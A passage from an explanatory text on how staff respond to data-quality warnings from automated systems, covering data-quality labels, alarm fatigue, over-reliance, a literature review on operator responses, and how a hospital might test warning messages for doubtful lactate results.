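Everyone with labels had the same data and method, so they should have produced the same ranking if they calculated correctly. Their disagreement probably came from arithmetic mistakes and shortcuts. A computer can do this calculation without mistakes, as the ward's program does when it recalculates a patient's risk over the plausible range of a doubtful lactate reading.

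Training may help. Moges, Van Vlasselaer and colleagues (2016), in *Determining the use of data quality metadata (DQM) for decision making purposes*, found that people with some knowledge of data quality used data-quality labels more and made more accurate decisions than people with none. Using the labels made decisions less efficient. If the knowledgeable participants were also better at the task for other reasons, training would help less than this comparison suggests. Moges and colleagues do not recommend labels as a general practice and advise organisations to test them in their own setting first.

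A clearer display could reduce the extra effort of using data-quality information. In *Enhancing decision-making with data quality metadata*, Shankaranarayanan and Zhu (2021) tested a visual interface with 51 participants. Participants reported less mental effort and made better decisions with the interface, though the researchers acknowledge that the sample was small.

### Alarm fatigue and over-reliance

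In the experiments by Shanks, by Price and Shanks, and by Shankaranarayanan and Zhu (2014), each participant made only one or two decisions, but a nurse may see dozens of warnings in a shift. *Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many false or unimportant alarms.

Fatigue can make a less sensitive check the better choice. In the earlier example of 1,000 lactate results, a check flagged 15 of the 20 bad results and 49 good ones. Suppose nurses follow up 90% of these flags in the first week but only 40% after three months. Suppose also that a less sensitive check flags 10 of the bad results and 5 good ones, and that nurses still follow up 90% of its flags after three months. By then, they would be following up about 9 bad results with the less sensitive check, compared with 6 with the original.

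| Check | Flags | Bad results followed up in the first week | Bad results followed up after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| sensitive | 64 | 13.5 | 6 |
| strict | 15 | 9 | 9 |

The comparison depends on response rates that are invented. A hospital can measure its own rates by recording what staff do after each warning. It needs to keep recording for months because the rates may look much better in the first week than in the rest of the year.

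*Over-reliance* is accepting automated advice without checking it enough. Warnings can encourage it because people may assume that an answer without a warning is sound. Similarly, some US targeting staff reportedly expected Maven to catch outdated intelligence.

This assumption can leave people worse off than they would be without warnings. In the earlier example of 10,000 inputs, the model made about 446 errors, 65 in flagged cases and 381 in unflagged ones. Suppose staff without a warning system would catch half of all the errors, leaving 223. After the hospital installs the check, staff examine only the flagged cases and catch every error there, but they miss all 381 errors in the unflagged cases. To do as well as before, they would also have to catch 41% of the errors in unflagged cases.

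A test of a warning system should include wrong answers that carry no warning. If every wrong answer in the test is flagged, staff who trust the check completely will get a perfect score.

### Warnings that never reach an operator

Studies of input checks seldom measure how people respond to warnings. Gopinath and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of AI in embedded systems and found that most methods act inside the software, for example by rejecting an input, blocking a data source or switching to a fallback. One study reported telling an operator in ordinary language that an input was out-of-distribution, but it did not evaluate how operators interpreted the message or responded to it. None of the other 26 evaluated how operators act on evidence about data quality.

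The review covers peer-reviewed work in English from January 2020 to February 2026, found by searching three databases and then following the references and citations of the papers that turned up. The database search required words about trust as well as data quality and AI, so it could miss a study of how pilots or machine operators respond to sensor alarms. The first author selected and classified the studies, and nobody repeated that work independently. The apartment experiments are outside the review's scope because they are older and do not involve embedded systems. The review is good evidence that this branch of engineering has neglected the operator, but it does not show that nobody has studied the question.

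### A score, a named fault or an instruction

If a patient's lactate result is ten hours old, the ward's screen could display "Data quality 0.4", "Lactate ten hours old" or "Repeat the lactate now". The score is short, but the doctor has to find out what is wrong. Naming the fault lets the doctor use information the program lacks, such as a newer result the laboratory has just phoned through, but the doctor must know how quickly lactate can change. The instruction needs the least interpretation and may suit a new nurse, but if the screen gives no reason for it, the nurse cannot easily tell when it is wrong.

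The experiments tested other comparisons.

| Comparison | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| two-level label or number | Chengalur-Smith and colleagues | inconclusive |
| number or no label | Shanks | choices changed with one of two sorting methods |
| explained traffic light or no label | Price and Shanks | no clear change in choices, some slower decisions |
| number with a method for using it, or no label | Shankaranarayanan and Zhu (2014) | choices changed, but some groups agreed less |

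Even, Shankaranarayanan and Watts (2006), in *Enhancing decision making with process metadata*, came closer to testing an explanation by supplementing ordinary quality ratings with information about how the data had been created and delivered. An exploratory test suggested that this history improved decisions by making the decision process more efficient, but a history does not necessarily identify a specific fault. None of the experiments in the table compared a score with a named fault or with an instruction to repeat a measurement. Shankaranarayanan and Zhu gave their students a method for calculating with doubtful data, not for replacing them.

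A hospital could test the three messages by randomly assigning each staff member to one and giving everyone the same simulated patients. The test should include false warnings, to see whether the instruction makes staff repeat unnecessary tests. Suppose 60% of staff repeat the lactate after seeing a score and 75% do so after seeing a named fault. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the hospital would need about 150 people in each group, roughly ten times as many as Price and Shanks had.
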